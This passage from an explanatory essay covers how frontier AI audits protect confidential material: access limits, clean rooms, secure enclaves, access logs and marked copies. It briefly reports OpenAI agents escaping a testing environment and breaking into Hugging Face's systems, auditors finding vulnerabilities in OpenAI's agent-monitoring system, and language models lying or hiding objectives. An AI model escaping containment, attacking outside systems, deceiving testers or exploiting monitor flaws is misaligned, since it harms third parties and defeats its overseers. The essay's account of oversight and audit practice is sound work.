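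The levels leave open which members of a team get the access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several safeguards for this. Different auditors can assess different parts of a company, and a few of them can view the most sensitive items at its offices under a stricter NDA. The paper also recommends borrowing "clean teams" from company mergers. Members of a clean team see a company's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would create a conflict of interest. If material is too sensitive to share with any auditor, an AI system might summarise it for them, though they would need some way to check the summary.

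A company that decides what its auditors need could use least privilege as an excuse to withhold embarrassing evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the access agreement to set conditions for widening, narrowing or ending access, and want an independent mediator to settle disputes quickly. They also think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against the company's claim (an "adverse inference"). This gives the company a reason to agree to narrow, supervised access rather than refuse outright.

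Similar choices arise when auditors report their findings. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, the executives concerned and sometimes regulators, a lightly redacted version to other staff and government bodies, and a summary to the public. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, which may need the details of a flaw to repair it. It recommends openness by default, except for dangerous test data and methods of attack. Evaluators can instead publish how they built and validated a dangerous dataset, perhaps with some artificial examples. The guidance also recommends holding back part of a test set so that later models cannot learn all the answers. A developer may therefore need every detail of a safeguard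 flaw but not the auditor's future test questions. METR gives its own views on company disclosure in *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (June 2025).

### What recipients can infer and what they can miss

Dividing the material protects it only if each piece reveals little about the rest. ISED advises evaluators to analyse what others could infer from a disclosure before making it. Such inferences can be hard to foresee. For example, an evaluator can use the word probabilities at Charnock and colleagues' second level to work out details of the model's design, even though the probabilities look harmless.

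At its last step, a typical language model uses a linear calculation to turn an internal list of h numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of possible next words or word fragments. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only h independent directions, however many lists an evaluator collects. By counting those directions, an evaluator can find h, which is the model's internal width and a clue to its size. A company that withheld its design documents but supplied complete lists of probabilities would still reveal this width.

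Auditors can also carry knowledge between companies without copying anything. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several developers may do this inadvertently. For example, an auditor who has seen a method fail at one company might steer another away from it with a single question. Dividing documents among auditors does little to prevent this if the same person works for both companies.

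A truthful denial can reveal a secret. Suppose a reporter knows METR is testing a model from one of four companies and asks an employee about each. If the employee denies three and declines to discuss the fourth, the reporter can infer that it is the fourth. METR's policy therefore warns that staff can easily slip up by confirming that METR does not have access to something. Staff can avoid the problem only by giving the same non-answer every time, even when a denial would be harmless.

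Limiting what each auditor sees can also weaken the audit. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that comes from treating one part of a company or its technology as if it were the whole. Safe components can combine into an unsafe system. In the example of the 12 auditors, the biologists might find that the model gives useful weapons advice when its safeguards are off, and judge this acceptable because the safeguards are normally on. The security specialists might find a way to switch the safeguards off, and rate it as a moderate flaw because they do not know what the model would then reveal. Both judgments are reasonable given the evidence each group had, but together the findings mean that someone could switch off the safeguards and get useful weapons advice, which is a serious danger.

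One remedy is to let the two lead auditors read everything. This would raise the total number of readers across the five items from 16 to 24, and the yearly chance of a leak of the biological notes from 2.0% to 3.9%. Another remedy, which would expose the notes to fewer people, follows from a recommendation by Brundage and colleagues that findings should state the assumptions they depend on. The biologists would write that their conclusion holds only while the safeguards work, and a lead auditor could compare this with the security specialists' summary without reading anyone's notes. This would catch the danger in the example, but not one that depends on an assumption nobody thought to write down. For a model that might be very dangerous, the extra exposure from letting two people read everything seems worth accepting.

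### How much access an audit needs

Companies and auditors have mostly argued about access without measuring what it adds. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured it for three tasks in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They built simulated auditors, small neural networks trained to reach a verdict about another model from whatever they could observe of it. They varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the other model's internals it could see.

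In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people on average. Deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditors. This makes sense because the auditor was estimating a difference between averages of the model's outputs. A company that allowed plenty of queries could reasonably refuse to show such an auditor the model's internals.

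In another task, the auditor had to detect a developer that cheated by reporting the model's answer to a different question. Goyal and colleagues measured detection on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors who saw only the model's final yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they made. Seeing the numerical score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average. Two of the model's three internal layers added another 0.06 and 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing.

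The remaining task, scored on the same scale, was to detect lies by four language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. Access to the internal layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, an auditor who had 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 of an auditor who had 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. An auditor with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. A company whose transcripts are full of customers' secrets could therefore show auditors fewer of them and open one layer of the model, with little harm to this particular audit.

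The results do not support a single limit for every model, because the deeper layers of one of the four, Mistral, kept yielding useful information. Even with full access and the most data, the lie detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. For some kinds of lies, access to more of the model made the detectors perform worse, perhaps because they had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

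Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that three tasks cannot represent all audits. Two of the tasks used tiny models, and the study measured access to a model's layers, not to the documents, training records and staff that embedded evaluators now want to see. Such material can matter a great deal. In an earlier experiment they cite, a team with a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective that a team with ordinary access did not. Their method is also hard to use in practice for setting limits, because someone must first have full access to comparable models, and know the right answers, to find out how much an auditor could do with less access.

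After an accident, investigators may not know which claims to check. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues recount that three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require running all the models involved, seeing complete transcripts or the agents' environments, and interviewing staff. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. A company can still limit how many investigators it admits and how long they have access, but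 it cannot know at the start which files they will need.

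## Letting auditors examine material without keeping a copy

An auditor may not need a copy of a file to read it. If every copy stays with the company, the company can end access when the audit ends, and an intruder who breaks into the auditor's computers finds less to steal. A simple way to do this is to have auditors read files in a supervised room. The company can also use computer chips that run a test and release only its result.

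### Reading rooms and company devices

In a supervised reading room, the company provides documents on paper or on a computer with no network connection. Auditors leave their phones outside, a staff member watches them read, and the company checks any notes before they leave the room. This works well for material that a few people can read in a day or two, such as board minutes or notes from biological tests. It works badly for 50,000 transcripts, which nobody can read without a search tool, or for source code that auditors need to run.

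A company-issued laptop can provide those tools. The company can disable its USB ports, restrict the websites it can reach and record which files the auditor opens. If the laptop has to stay in the building, the auditor is less likely to lose it.

METR and Redwood Research tried this arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The two researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, both had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI-issued devices that "never left the premises". The escorts were OpenAI employees, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report.

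OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October, about ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood were not free to disclose redactions independently. Readers of the summary therefore cannot rely on the evaluators to reveal what OpenAI removed or how much it mattered. The two groups said that the pilot was not intended to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public and that they expected more openness in future evaluations.

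The arrangement seems to have protected OpenAI's files well. Only two outsiders had access, and because they worked on OpenAI's devices, a hacker who broke into METR or Redwood should have found none of OpenAI's code there. Despite the restrictions, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Updates* lists a similar exercise at Anthropic, published in March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the company's monitoring and security systems and also found several. Neither exercise shows how many flaws the researchers missed.

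Auditors who can work only on the premises may run out of time. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described their six-day inquiry at OpenAI into the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI at first gave them two days and later invited them back twice. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. With a copy of the records, the team could have spent another month checking the agents' work. The inquiry was more open about redactions than the monitoring pilot, however. Its published account stated that,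 except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

Mother Jones reports that under the November agreements OpenAI often approves each member of an assessment team and can choose which staff they speak to. A company has good security reasons to check the people it lets into its offices, but it could use the same power to keep out critics. Escorts make it harder for visitors to copy files, but an engineer may be less frank about a failed safeguard if a colleague is listening.

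### Virtual clean rooms and remote testing

A virtual clean room is a reading room that auditors can use remotely. The auditor logs in to a computer on the company's servers and sees only a picture of its screen. The files stay on the servers, where the auditor can search them and run programs on them. The company turns off downloading, printing and copying text to the auditor's own machine. To take something out, such as a table of results, the auditor places it in an export folder. A reviewer then looks for customers' names, source code or long extracts from transcripts, and either releases the file or returns it with a reason.

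Export review protects large secrets much better than small ones. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, so its weights fill two terabytes. If an auditor can export at most 100 kilobytes a day, smuggling out the weights would take about 55,000 years. But 100 kilobytes is about 40 pages of plain text, enough to describe a training method or a dangerous biological procedure. The size limit would not stop a file that small, so the reviewer would have to recognise what it contained.

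An auditor working at home can also photograph the screen. If each screen shows 3,000 characters, 500 photographs would capture 1.5 million characters, or about 600 pages. A company worried about this can require auditors to use the virtual clean room from a supervised office, though this removes most of the convenience of remote access.

The reviewer is usually the company's employee and may be tempted to hold back embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones. An agreement can reduce this risk by listing the permitted reasons for refusal and setting a deadline for each decision. It can also let the auditors publish the number of refusals, which reveals nothing about the withheld results.

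Most testing of frontier models uses a simpler arrangement, in which the company keeps the model on its own servers and the auditor's software sends it requests through an application programming interface (API). For its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) used an API to test the final model and a version it called "railfree". It could also read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI supplied a guide to running the model in OpenAI's coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary.

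With this arrangement, METR never needs a copy of the weights. But it does receive the model's answers and reasoning, which may contain some of the secrets that a clean room would keep inside. Protecting those transcripts then depends on METR's own security.

### Protecting the auditor's secrets from the company

All of these arrangements let the company closely observe the auditors' work. An escort can see which files interest the auditors, and the operator of an API can record every question they send. This can expose the auditors' own secrets, especially test questions whose answers a later model could learn.

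The company might also learn enough to prepare for the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare this with Volkswagen's emissions scandal. Software in some of Volkswagen's cars used the steering wheel position, speed and other clues to recognise an official test, and then changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when an outside test is taking place and keeps control of the model throughout.

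Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. If the two sets overlap (P_M ∩ R_E is not empty), there is a privacy problem, as when the evaluator needs training records that the owner wants to keep private. Let P_E be what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and R_M what the owner needs from the evaluator. If P_E and R_M also overlap, the problem is mutual. This can easily happen, because an owner that has lent out a model without safeguards wants to know that nobody is misusing it, and the obvious way to find out is to read the evaluator's questions.

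Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to store what passes through the API. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise. For this reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles for testing machine reasoning, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private set away from the company's servers.

Letting the developer watch an evaluation could help evaluators find more problems. After METR's predecessor, ARC, tested an early Anthropic model, Anthropic's staff concluded that they could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but argue that developers could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more access and information, without seeing the tests. Evaluators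 might waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but their results would be more independent.

A neutral intermediary could see both the model and the test and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the company would have to give up some control, and the intermediary would also receive everyone's confidential information. Several research groups have tried to use cryptography instead. For instance, zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. The two designs that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed protect the model but assume that its owner can see the whole audit.

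### Secure hardware

A more promising way to protect both sides is a secure enclave, a part of a computer chip that isolates a program and its data even from the computer's owner. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program the enclave has loaded. An audit in an enclave could work as follows:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a program that will put questions to a model, score the answers and release certain results. Both can read the program, because it contains neither the model nor the questions. Each computes its hash, which changes if anyone alters the program.
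2. The computer loads the program into the enclave. The chip computes the hash of what it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that comes from the manufacturer.
3. Each side checks that the signature is genuine and that the hash matches the agreed program. The company then sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions. Only this enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test inside the enclave. The company cannot see the questions, and the auditor cannot see the weights or the individual answers.
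5. The enclave releases the agreed result, with a signed record containing the hashes of the program, the weights and the questions. It then erases everything else.

The record proves that a particular program produced a particular score from a particular model and set of questions. It does not prove that the questions were any good, or that the company gives the same model to its customers. To prove that the model is the same, the company would also have to show that the weights on its public servers have the same hash, and that it has not added other software that changes the model's behaviour. As a modest first step, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a company could give each version of a model an arbitrary identifier, so that outsiders can tell versions apart without learning how they differ. Without stronger proof, outsiders would have to trust the company to use the identifiers honestly.

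Both sides also have to trust the chip. If someone with physical access to the machine extracts the chip's secret key, they can forge attestations. An auditor should be particularly wary if the machine belongs to the company under audit.

The result can reveal more than the company intended. A total score on 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values and carries at most about 10 bits of information. A list of which questions the model passed carries up to 1,000 bits, and a dishonest auditor could try to design questions whose pass-or-fail results reveal a secret. A cautious company would therefore release only the total, but an honest auditor may need the list, because a model that fails ten questions about poisons is more worrying than one that fails ten about spelling.

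Enclave audits are still prototypes. Bucknall and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration by Trask and others that could only run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions. It hid the model's weights from the evaluator but revealed its architecture, the internal design that many companies keep secret. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl and colleagues (2025) built another prototype and ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. This showed that the method can work on a real language model, but anyone could already download that model's weights. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

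Auditors currently examine unreleased frontier models through APIs and supervised work at the company. Even a perfect enclave would not replace the supervised work. The researchers in the OpenAI pilot read code, asked about it and decided what to try next, and nobody could have written those steps into an agreed program beforehand. Enclaves are better suited to a test that an auditor wants to repeat on every new model without revealing the questions.

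### Access logs and the Reality Winner case

A company that keeps the only copy can also log which accounts opened, searched, printed or exported a file, and when. After a leak, investigators can use this access log to shorten the list of suspects.

The US National Security Agency used printing records to help trace a leak in 2017, after Reality Winner, who worked for one of its contractors, sent the news outlet The Intercept a secret report on Russian hacking before the 2016 election. The outlet showed the government a copy to confirm that it was genuine. According to an FBI agent's affidavit, the pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out of the building. The agency's records showed that six people had printed it. The agency searched their desk computers and found that only Winner had exchanged emails with the outlet. She admitted the leak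 when FBI agents questioned her.

The emails were weak evidence on their own, because they dated from March, weeks before the report existed, and concerned a podcast. They became important because print records had narrowed the suspects to six people. If the six were equally suspect at first, each had a 16.7% chance of being the source. Suppose that the source would have such emails half the time and an innocent employee 1% of the time. Finding them on only one of the six computers raises the probability that its user was the source to about 95%. Without the print records, finding them for only one of 200 possible readers would have raised that probability to only 33%. The Marshal in the Dobbs inquiry was in a worse position, because many of the Supreme Court's printers had kept too few records to narrow the list.

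The print records helped because Winner had leaked a printed copy. If someone else had photographed the report on a screen, the log would have pointed to six innocent people. Photographing a screen or taking notes by hand leaves no entry beyond the ordinary one for opening the file. Someone who repeats a finding from memory may have last opened the file months before. Logs also identify accounts rather than people, so an auditor who borrows a colleague's password can put that colleague under suspicion.

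Auditors routinely open confidential files, so a log is most useful for tracing a leak when it records which files each auditor opened and the auditors open different ones. Suppose 20 auditors each open a random tenth of a large archive of transcripts, and a newspaper then quotes three of the transcripts. An innocent auditor would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having opened all three. If the log recorded only who had entered the archive, all 20 would remain suspects. Even the detailed log would be misleading if two auditors had discussed the transcripts with each other.

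Detailed logs make the mutual privacy problem worse because the company can read them during the audit and see which suspicions the auditors are investigating. A neutral intermediary could hold the logs and open them only after a suspected leak. This would also stop the company from altering them.

### Security at the auditor

When auditors do hold confidential material, its safety depends on their own systems. METR (2026) described two incidents from that year in its *Update on Security at METR*. METR divides its data into four categories by sensitivity. The least sensitive is published work, followed by unpublished work on public models. The third category covers private models' outputs, hidden chains of thought, and the keys that give access to them. The fourth and most sensitive includes training methods, release dates and developers' internal incidents. METR restricts access to the third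 and fourth categories.

The first incident began in March 2026 with a researcher who had no access to either of those categories. The researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app that AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its API key, the code that gives access to a developer's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run public models, consuming about $600,000 worth of computing that the developer had given METR for free.

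METR failed to notice for several reasons. Its evaluations often use enormous amounts of computing and produce strange errors, so heavy use did not look suspicious. Not all users of its dashboard could see the requests that had exceeded the developer's limits. METR was not paying for the computing, so it received no large bill, and it could not cap spending on the key.

In May, METR learned from a tip-off that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated.

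Around the same time, a bug let outsiders search a METR database through its public transcript viewer and reach unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain only work on public models, but some output from sensitive models had ended up in it. METR took the faulty part offline during the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later found and reported it, and METR paid a reward.

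The attackers had briefly probed this part of the system, but METR's investigation, which included its security consultants, found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data. Still, two mistakes had together exposed confidential model output to anyone who found the bug. Once the data was in the wrong database, neither an NDA nor careful staff training would have helped. A developer's clean room would have prevented this particular exposure because the output would never have reached METR's servers.

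METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems, set up alerts for unusual use of keys, made its login credentials expire sooner and hired a head of security. It could afford these changes because it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, as it announced in August. An auditing firm with five staff might have nobody working on security, so a developer could reasonably insist that it do its most sensitive work on the developer's premises.

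## Marking each recipient's copy

When a company lets auditors keep copies of a report, it can give each copy a per-recipient mark, a small difference that distinguishes it from all the others. Using such marks to trace a leak is called a canary trap. Tom Clancy coined the name in his 1987 novel *Patriot Games*, though intelligence agencies already used the method. Clancy's hero, a CIA analyst, writes six versions of every summary paragraph in a secret document and gives each reader a different combination. He makes these paragraphs lurid so that reporters will want to quote them word for word.

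### How a canary trap works

For a written report, the procedure could be as follows:

1. The author looks for places where the text can vary harmlessly. At each of these variation points, the author writes two versions, such as "for example" and "for instance", and labels them 0 and 1.
2. A computer gives each recipient a random pattern of 0s and 1s, with one digit for each variation point, and checks that no two recipients have the same pattern.
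3. The computer produces each recipient's copy from that person's pattern.
4. The company stores the key, which is the table linking patterns to names, where neither the recipients nor most of its own staff can open it.
5. After a leak, investigators find the variation points in the leaked text, read off the digits and look in the key for recipients whose patterns agree.

The company needs to protect the key well, because anyone who has it could leak a copy made with a colleague's pattern, or edit the key after a leak to blame someone else. To guard against later editing, the company can give a neutral party a hash of the key before it sends out any copies. It also has to mark its own staff's copies, or it won't be able to trace a leak from inside the company.

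### How much text investigators need

Five variation points give 2⁵ = 32 patterns and six give 2⁶ = 64, so 40 recipients need at least six. If there are only six and the leaked text contains just five of them, investigators won't be able to tell some recipients apart.

A company would therefore use many more. Suppose it spreads 60 points evenly over a 30-page report. A single leaked page then contains about two points. Their four possible combinations narrow 40 suspects to about 10 at best, and a sentence quoted in a newspaper may well contain no points at all.

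If the patterns are random, an innocent recipient has a 1/2ᵏ chance of matching all k surviving points. The table assumes one guilty recipient and 39 innocent ones.

| Pages leaked | Surviving points | Chance that a given innocent recipient matches | Chance that at least one of the 39 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 4 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 64 | 45.9% |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 3.7% |
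| 10 | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.004% |

Six surviving points could distinguish all 40 people, but with random patterns there is nearly an even chance that an innocent person's copy matches too. The company could avoid this by giving each person a different six-digit code and repeating it every three pages, so that any three consecutive pages would identify one copy. But copies whose codes differ in one digit would differ at only 10 of the 60 points, compared with about 30 for random patterns, so a few copying errors could more easily make one look like the other.

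Investigators can allow for such errors if enough points survive. If they accept a match on at least 18 of 20 points, an innocent recipient's chance of matching rises from about one in a million to about one in 5,000, and the chance that at least one of the 39 innocent recipients matches is still below 1%.

More versions at each point also help. In Clancy's scheme, two quoted paragraphs have 36 possible combinations, which would leave two or three suspects among his 96 numbered copies. Three paragraphs have 216. But it is hard to write six harmless versions of the same paragraph, particularly in a technical report. All these figures apply only if nobody has paraphrased the text or merged several copies.

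### Which marks survive copying

Besides changing the wording, a company can mark a copy by varying its spacing or layout, hiding a code in the file's metadata (information stored with the file, such as its author and date), or planting an invented entry in a list.

| Mark | Screenshot or photograph | Retyping | Short quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Survives | Survives if the typist copies exactly | Survives only if the quotation includes a variation point |
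| Spacing, such as a line moved by a fraction of a millimetre | Often survives if the image is sharp | Lost | Lost |
| Layout, such as different line breaks | Survives | Usually lost | Lost |
| File metadata | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Planted entry | Survives if the entry is in the picture | Survives if the typist includes the entry | Usually lost |

Metadata works well for tracing accidental leaks, even though it looks useless in this table, because an auditor who attaches the wrong file to an email sends the metadata too. Invisible characters between words also help with accidents, since they often survive copying and pasting, though not a screenshot. Someone who leaks on purpose and takes a little care will avoid both, so catching deliberate leaks depends mainly on varying the wording between copies.

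Many colour laser printers, without the user's knowledge, cover each page with tiny yellow dots that encode the printer's serial number and the time of printing. Security researchers found such dots in the published scan of the report Reality Winner leaked, though the FBI's affidavit relied on records of who had printed it.

### The Alberta voter list

In 2026, fake entries in a voter list helped trace a leak of personal information about 2.9 million people in the Canadian province of Alberta. The provincial agency Elections Alberta keeps the list, which includes voters' names, home addresses and telephone numbers. It gives copies to political parties, members of the legislature and candidates, who may use them only for a few purposes, such as contacting voters and raising money. The agency adds different fake voters to each copy so that it can tell whose copy has leaked.

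The Centurion Project, a group campaigning for Alberta's independence, put voters' names and addresses into an online database so volunteers could look up people they knew. Anyone with the link could search it, according to Global News, and it included the home addresses of judges, prosecutors and journalists.

Global News' *Alberta voter list leak is a potential public safety disaster* reports that the journalist Jen Gerson gave Elections Alberta an early warning on 31 March, after finding that anyone with basic web skills could download the whole database. On 10 April, the elections commissioner replied that she lacked reasonable grounds to investigate. The province had recently raised the legal threshold for opening an investigation, and Elections Alberta's *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026) blames this change for hampering the agency's work.

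The agency says it received credible information on 27 April. Two days later, one of its technology directors compiled 2,587 fake names from the copies the agency had distributed and wrote a program to search for them in the database. The program found 87, which matched the copy given to the Republican Party of Alberta, a small pro-independence party. These figures come from an affidavit described in Agriville's *Separatist leader accused of misusing Alberta electors list refuses to co-operate*, a news story reposted on a farming forum. The agency could probably have identified the party's copy weeks earlier if it had searched for the fake names when Gerson wrote.

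The search also worked because the group had published so many entries. The list had 87 fake names among 2.9 million entries, so a random extract of 10,000 would have had only a 26% chance of containing any of them.

On 30 April, a judge ordered the Centurion Project to stop using the list, and the database went offline that morning. Elections Alberta's *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026) says the order also gave the group and the party four days to name everyone with whom they had shared the list or access to it. The agency sent 566 letters telling people to stop using the data, and 21 of the recipients had full copies. This count may be too low, because Global News' *Scope of how many people accessed leaked voter list may be incomplete* (2026) reports that one of two journalists who opened the database on its last day never received a letter. Narcity's *Alberta government argues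 voter list changes won't affect upcoming referendum* reports that by October, the agency thought thousands of people might have seen the list.

The fake names identified which organisation's copy had got out, but not the person responsible. The agency's lawyer told the court he was certain which list it was but did not know how it had changed hands, according to CityNews' *Injunction granted to shutter database of Alberta voter info published by separatists* (2026). He said a party representative might have handed it over, or someone might have picked it up from a desk. The BC Freedom of Information and Privacy Association's *Inappropriate distribution of Alberta’s List of Electors* (2026) also raised the possibility that an outsider had got into the party's systems, which would make it a breach rather than a leak.

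Cameron Davies, the party's leader, said the party had given contractors access to the list, as the law allows, and had withdrawn it after learning of the alleged misuse. The agency replied that the party was responsible for what its contractors did, according to Western Standard's *Republican Party of Alberta gave third-party individuals access to electoral data*. David Parker, who led the Centurion Project, said he had obtained the data from a vendor but refused to name it, citing a non-disclosure agreement. The party denies wrongdoing, and the investigations were continuing in late November. If each contractor had received a separately marked copy, the fake names might have shown which one to question. An auditing firm with 20 staff needs 20 marked copies, because if they all shared one copy and it leaked, investigators would have 20 suspects.

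Tracing the list could not make the addresses secret again. Alberta's privacy commissioner warned of a real risk of significant harm to some voters, such as police officers and people fleeing violent partners (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, *Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta issues statement regarding unauthorized distribution*, 2026). The agency also began checking petitions for the fake names, since a fake voter's signature would suggest that someone had copied names from the leaked list.

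The agency knew whose copy had leaked but still faced blame. A proposed class action accuses the agency, the government and the party of failing to protect the data (Farrell, 2026, *Lawsuit filed over voter privacy breach affecting almost three million Albertans*). No court has tested the allegations.

Other parties lost access too. In September, the government temporarily gave every party only the number of voters in each area, according to Farrell's *Alberta changes voter list rules, eyes new legislation after privacy breach* (2026). The opposition New Democratic Party challenged this rule and lost on 9 October. Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta’s voter privacy and fatality inquiries bill gets royal assent* (2026) reported the final approval of a permanent law on 4 December, though some provisions were not yet in force. The bill required a refundable $100,000 deposit from each party and limited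 small parties' access to the districts where they had candidates, according to Western Standard's *UCP proposes crackdown on access to voters list, million-dollar penalties for misuse* (2026). An AI company might likewise react to a leak by cutting the access of auditors who had kept their copies safe.

### A leaked model and a leaked film

AI developers have also marked models. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral had not released for download. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old Mistral model.

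Mensch did not explain how the watermark worked or whether it had led Mistral to the customer, so it may have done little to identify the source. It also did not help Mistral recover the model. Mensch only suggested on the Hugging Face page that the person who posted the model might credit Mistral, and people kept downloading and adapting it.

Film studios have had clearer success with marking. Before the Academy Awards, they send voters private copies of films, known as screeners. For the 2004 awards, the studios marked each tape individually and required voters to sign an agreement to protect it. When a copy of *Something's Gotta Give* appeared online that January, investigators used the marks to trace it to Carmine Caridi, an actor and Academy member. Caridi told the FBI that he had been sending his screeners to an acquaintance in Illinois, Russell Sprague, who he thought was just a film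 enthusiast. The Academy expelled Caridi, and Sprague pleaded guilty to copyright infringement.

Investigators could trace the mark to a person because each tape had gone to one named voter, but they needed Caridi's account to identify Sprague, who had made the copies. Films are also unusually easy to protect this way because a pirate wants to distribute the whole film, which contains the marks, but someone leaking an evaluation can pass on the main finding in one sentence.

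### Keeping marks away from the findings

Elections Alberta could plant fake voters because a party loses little by writing to a few people who don't exist, but altering evaluation results can change an auditor's conclusions. Suppose a company's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model succeeds at 20% of a set of dangerous tasks. If the company marked one auditor's copy by changing the score from 19.8% to 20.1%, that auditor alone would conclude that the model required stronger safeguards.

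Smaller changes would also do damage. An auditor who recalculated an average and got a different answer could not tell whether the cause was a mark, a mistake or fraud. If a model deceived its testers in 3 of 1,000 transcripts, one invented transcript of deception would raise the apparent rate by about a third. A company therefore must not alter scores, sample sizes, margins of error, dates, descriptions of methods or the model's own words. It must not invent tests or leave out real ones to make copies differ.

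Changing ordinary words can also change a finding. "Unlikely" and "very unlikely" are different estimates of risk, and an auditor might reasonably read "several failures" as more than "a few failures". Safe variations include "for example" and "for instance", the position of a line break, and the order of a list when the order has no meaning. Ten items can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, which is more than the number of combinations from 21 two-way variations, but a leaker who quotes only one item doesn't reveal the order. A newspaper's copy editor will also standardise some of the most harmless variations, such as "12" and "twelve", which removes those marks.

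Someone who knows the subject needs to check each pair of phrases before the computer assigns patterns. Checking 60 pairs, one for each variation point, is much quicker than reading 40 complete reports. The company can also keep an unmarked master copy in a supervised reading room or with a neutral party, so that auditors who suspect their copy differs in substance from the others can check.

Marked files have different hashes, so auditors cannot compare hashes of the report to confirm that they hold the same evidence. One solution is to put the scores in a separate file that is identical for everyone and mark only the report that discusses them. If the layout varies, auditors will also need paragraph numbers, because page 12 of one copy may not match page 12 of another.

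Raw transcripts leave even less room for marks. A researcher studying deception may care about a hesitant phrase or an odd piece of punctuation, so the company can vary only what surrounds the text, such as the page layout, metadata or file order. Retyping an extract removes all of these marks, so an access log may be more useful.

A watermark in a model's weights poses a similar problem, because the auditor would be testing a slightly different model from the one the company releases. The company could run the main tests on an unmarked version to confirm that the difference does not matter, or keep the weights on its own servers and avoid the problem.

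If a recipient tells a rival that an unreleased model solved 62% of a benchmark, the score alone doesn't identify who leaked it, because all 40 copies must contain the same number. Canary traps therefore help least with some of the facts that are easiest to remember and repeat.

### Whether to tell auditors

A leaker who doesn't suspect secret marks has less reason to rewrite the text. But marks can't deter anyone who doesn't know they exist, and they may not stay secret for long in an audit. Two auditors who discuss the same paragraph may notice that their wording differs, and they could reasonably wonder whether the company has given them different results too.

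It seems better for the company to tell auditors, before they accept their copies, that each copy is unique and that the marks never affect the evidence. The agreement can name who holds the unmarked master copy and list the kinds of variation the company may use, without revealing where the variations are. Elections Alberta similarly says in public that each list contains features identifying its recipient, but gives few details.

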